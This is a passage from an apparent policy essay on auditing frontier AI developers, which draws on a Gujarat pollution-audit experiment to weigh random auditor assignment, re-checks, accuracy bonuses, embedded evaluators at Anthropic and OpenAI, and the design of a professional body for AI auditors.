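| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the study, they also made unannounced visits to some factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in each group.

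Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For particulates (fine solids such as soot), auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the new system and not from better auditors.

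Factories under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. Only water pollution clearly fell, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty factories under the old system also widened the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

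Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing more work, and re-checks do less good if a factory can still choose the most lenient auditor. They also warn that the results cover only two years, and that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

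### Six clients instead of 473

Gujarat's auditors had certificates and their regulator could expel them, but they were still dishonest when the factories paid them and nobody checked their readings. In Illinois, AI auditors will have no certificates, nobody will have the power to expel them, re-checks won't be compulsory, and developers will choose and pay them. The state's ban on paying auditors by results removes the crudest incentive to lie, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable report.

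A central pool would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers about 0.2% of its annual revenue. The state already charges large developers the cost of administering the act, so lawmakers could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency hire the auditors.

Random assignment is harder when there are so few auditors to choose from. About 40 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI for specialist non-profits and government institutes. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. A regulator could draw at random from the teams that have the right skills and no recent ties to the developer, though sometimes only one team might qualify. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where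 auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would with AI companies.

Having few large developers also makes it hard for auditors to avoid depending on a client. Suppose an audit firm earns all its income from six large developers, in equal shares. Each provides about 17%, above the 10% or 15% that often counts as a threat to independence in other fields. Most firms would have fewer clients and depend more on each. Other work, such as auditing a doctors' surgery's chatbot, would reduce that dependence.

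Re-checking one audit in five would deter few people in such a small market. At that rate, an auditor who falsified reports on 15 factories would have less than a 4% chance of avoiding every re-check, but an auditor with only two clients would have a 64% chance. An AI regulator should therefore re-check part of every audit. For the chatbot, a second reviewer could re-mark 300 of the 3,000 letters, chosen after the first auditor had finished.

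The bonus for accuracy would suit some parts of an AI audit much better than others. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for secretly changing what an inspector monitors and seeing whether the inspector reports the change. This would be easier to do by planting faults in 20 medical summaries than by altering a factory's wastewater. But there is no equivalent of a pollution reading for a company's safety culture. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor, both would have reason to give the expected verdict, and an auditor who found a fault that the other had missed would lose the bonus.

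### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, evaluators have to negotiate their own terms, including their access to the system, which shapes the entire method, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and their payment must not depend on the results. They choose their own measures and decide what counts as a failure. The standard also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access and publication. These terms are sensible, and readers of a report that follows them can learn what the evaluator could not examine. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it has the gap that Bak-Coleman found concerning recent employment and pending job offers.

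In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

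These evaluators should be able to see much more than anyone testing from outside. But the comparison with banks overstates their independence. A bank examiner works for a public regulator, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. METR also works inside OpenAI, so a blind spot among a few dozen people could affect reports on two of the leading developers.

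Delays could matter as much as redactions. If a company replaces its model every two months, a report published two months late describes a model most customers no longer use. Redactions are easier to police because someone who has read the full text can comment on them, as METR did for one developer's safety document. Illinois also requires developers to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A similar rule and a fixed limit on delays would strengthen the voluntary agreements.

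### Whose profession would it be?

A professional body would have to get its first members, money and rules from somewhere, and each likely source has its own interests. AI developers have the most expertise. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says in a report on its member firms' use of outside assessors that such assessments can confirm companies' claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts". Developers may be right that some tests are too sensitive to share. But if they also dominated the professional body, they would help to decide which contexts were appropriate, and colleagues could consider it unprofessional for an auditor to press for more.

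Large accounting firms have the most experience of auditing and of working with regulators. The Illinois act already uses a term from financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards". These firms could sign the reports and subcontract the technical work. This might produce good audits, because few laboratories know how to run a large engagement. It could also lead to a rule that only qualified accountants may sign. Brundage and colleagues worry about a related problem, where a lead auditor acts as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

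Training companies would benefit from a long syllabus and frequent renewals. These companies include BCS, which leads the British consortium and sells certificates itself. The consortium could reduce this conflict of interest by having one organisation write the requirements and others teach them, or by accepting anyone who passes a planted-fault test, however they learned.

Brundage and colleagues would protect the oversight board from capture mainly by giving a significant share of its seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. They would also fund it from several sources and let several governments appoint and remove members. The outsiders should include people who rely on audits, such as hospital managers and insurers, because they lose most from a lenient audit. But a board appointed by several governments might be slow and have trouble keeping up with models that change every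 few months.

Even an honest body could restrict entry too early. If it had set its rules in 2023, it might have required knowledge of chatbot jailbreaks that no longer work, but not of agents that fill in police forms. Because there are only a few hundred specialists, a strict entry rule could also leave companies with too few auditors. Those admitted could then raise their prices or cut corners, and the body would hesitate to expel any of them.

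Having no such body also creates problems. A developer that wants a lenient auditor can hire one whom other clients have dropped for careless work, and readers of the auditor's report have no register to check. Courts are a poor substitute. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit firms have far less money than developers, so fear of a lawsuit may make them turn down the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but somebody would still have to judge whether an auditor had done so.

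A state could have the power to expel auditors without setting a strict entry exam. It could keep an open register of lead auditors, with a low fee and no required degree, and re-check part of every report they sign. Its board could suspend anyone who had invented results or repeatedly missed obvious faults. Because Illinois requires a named person to sign, the board could remove that person without closing a firm the market needs. After a few years, the re-checks would show what the worst auditors had missed, and the board could base its first exam on those cases.
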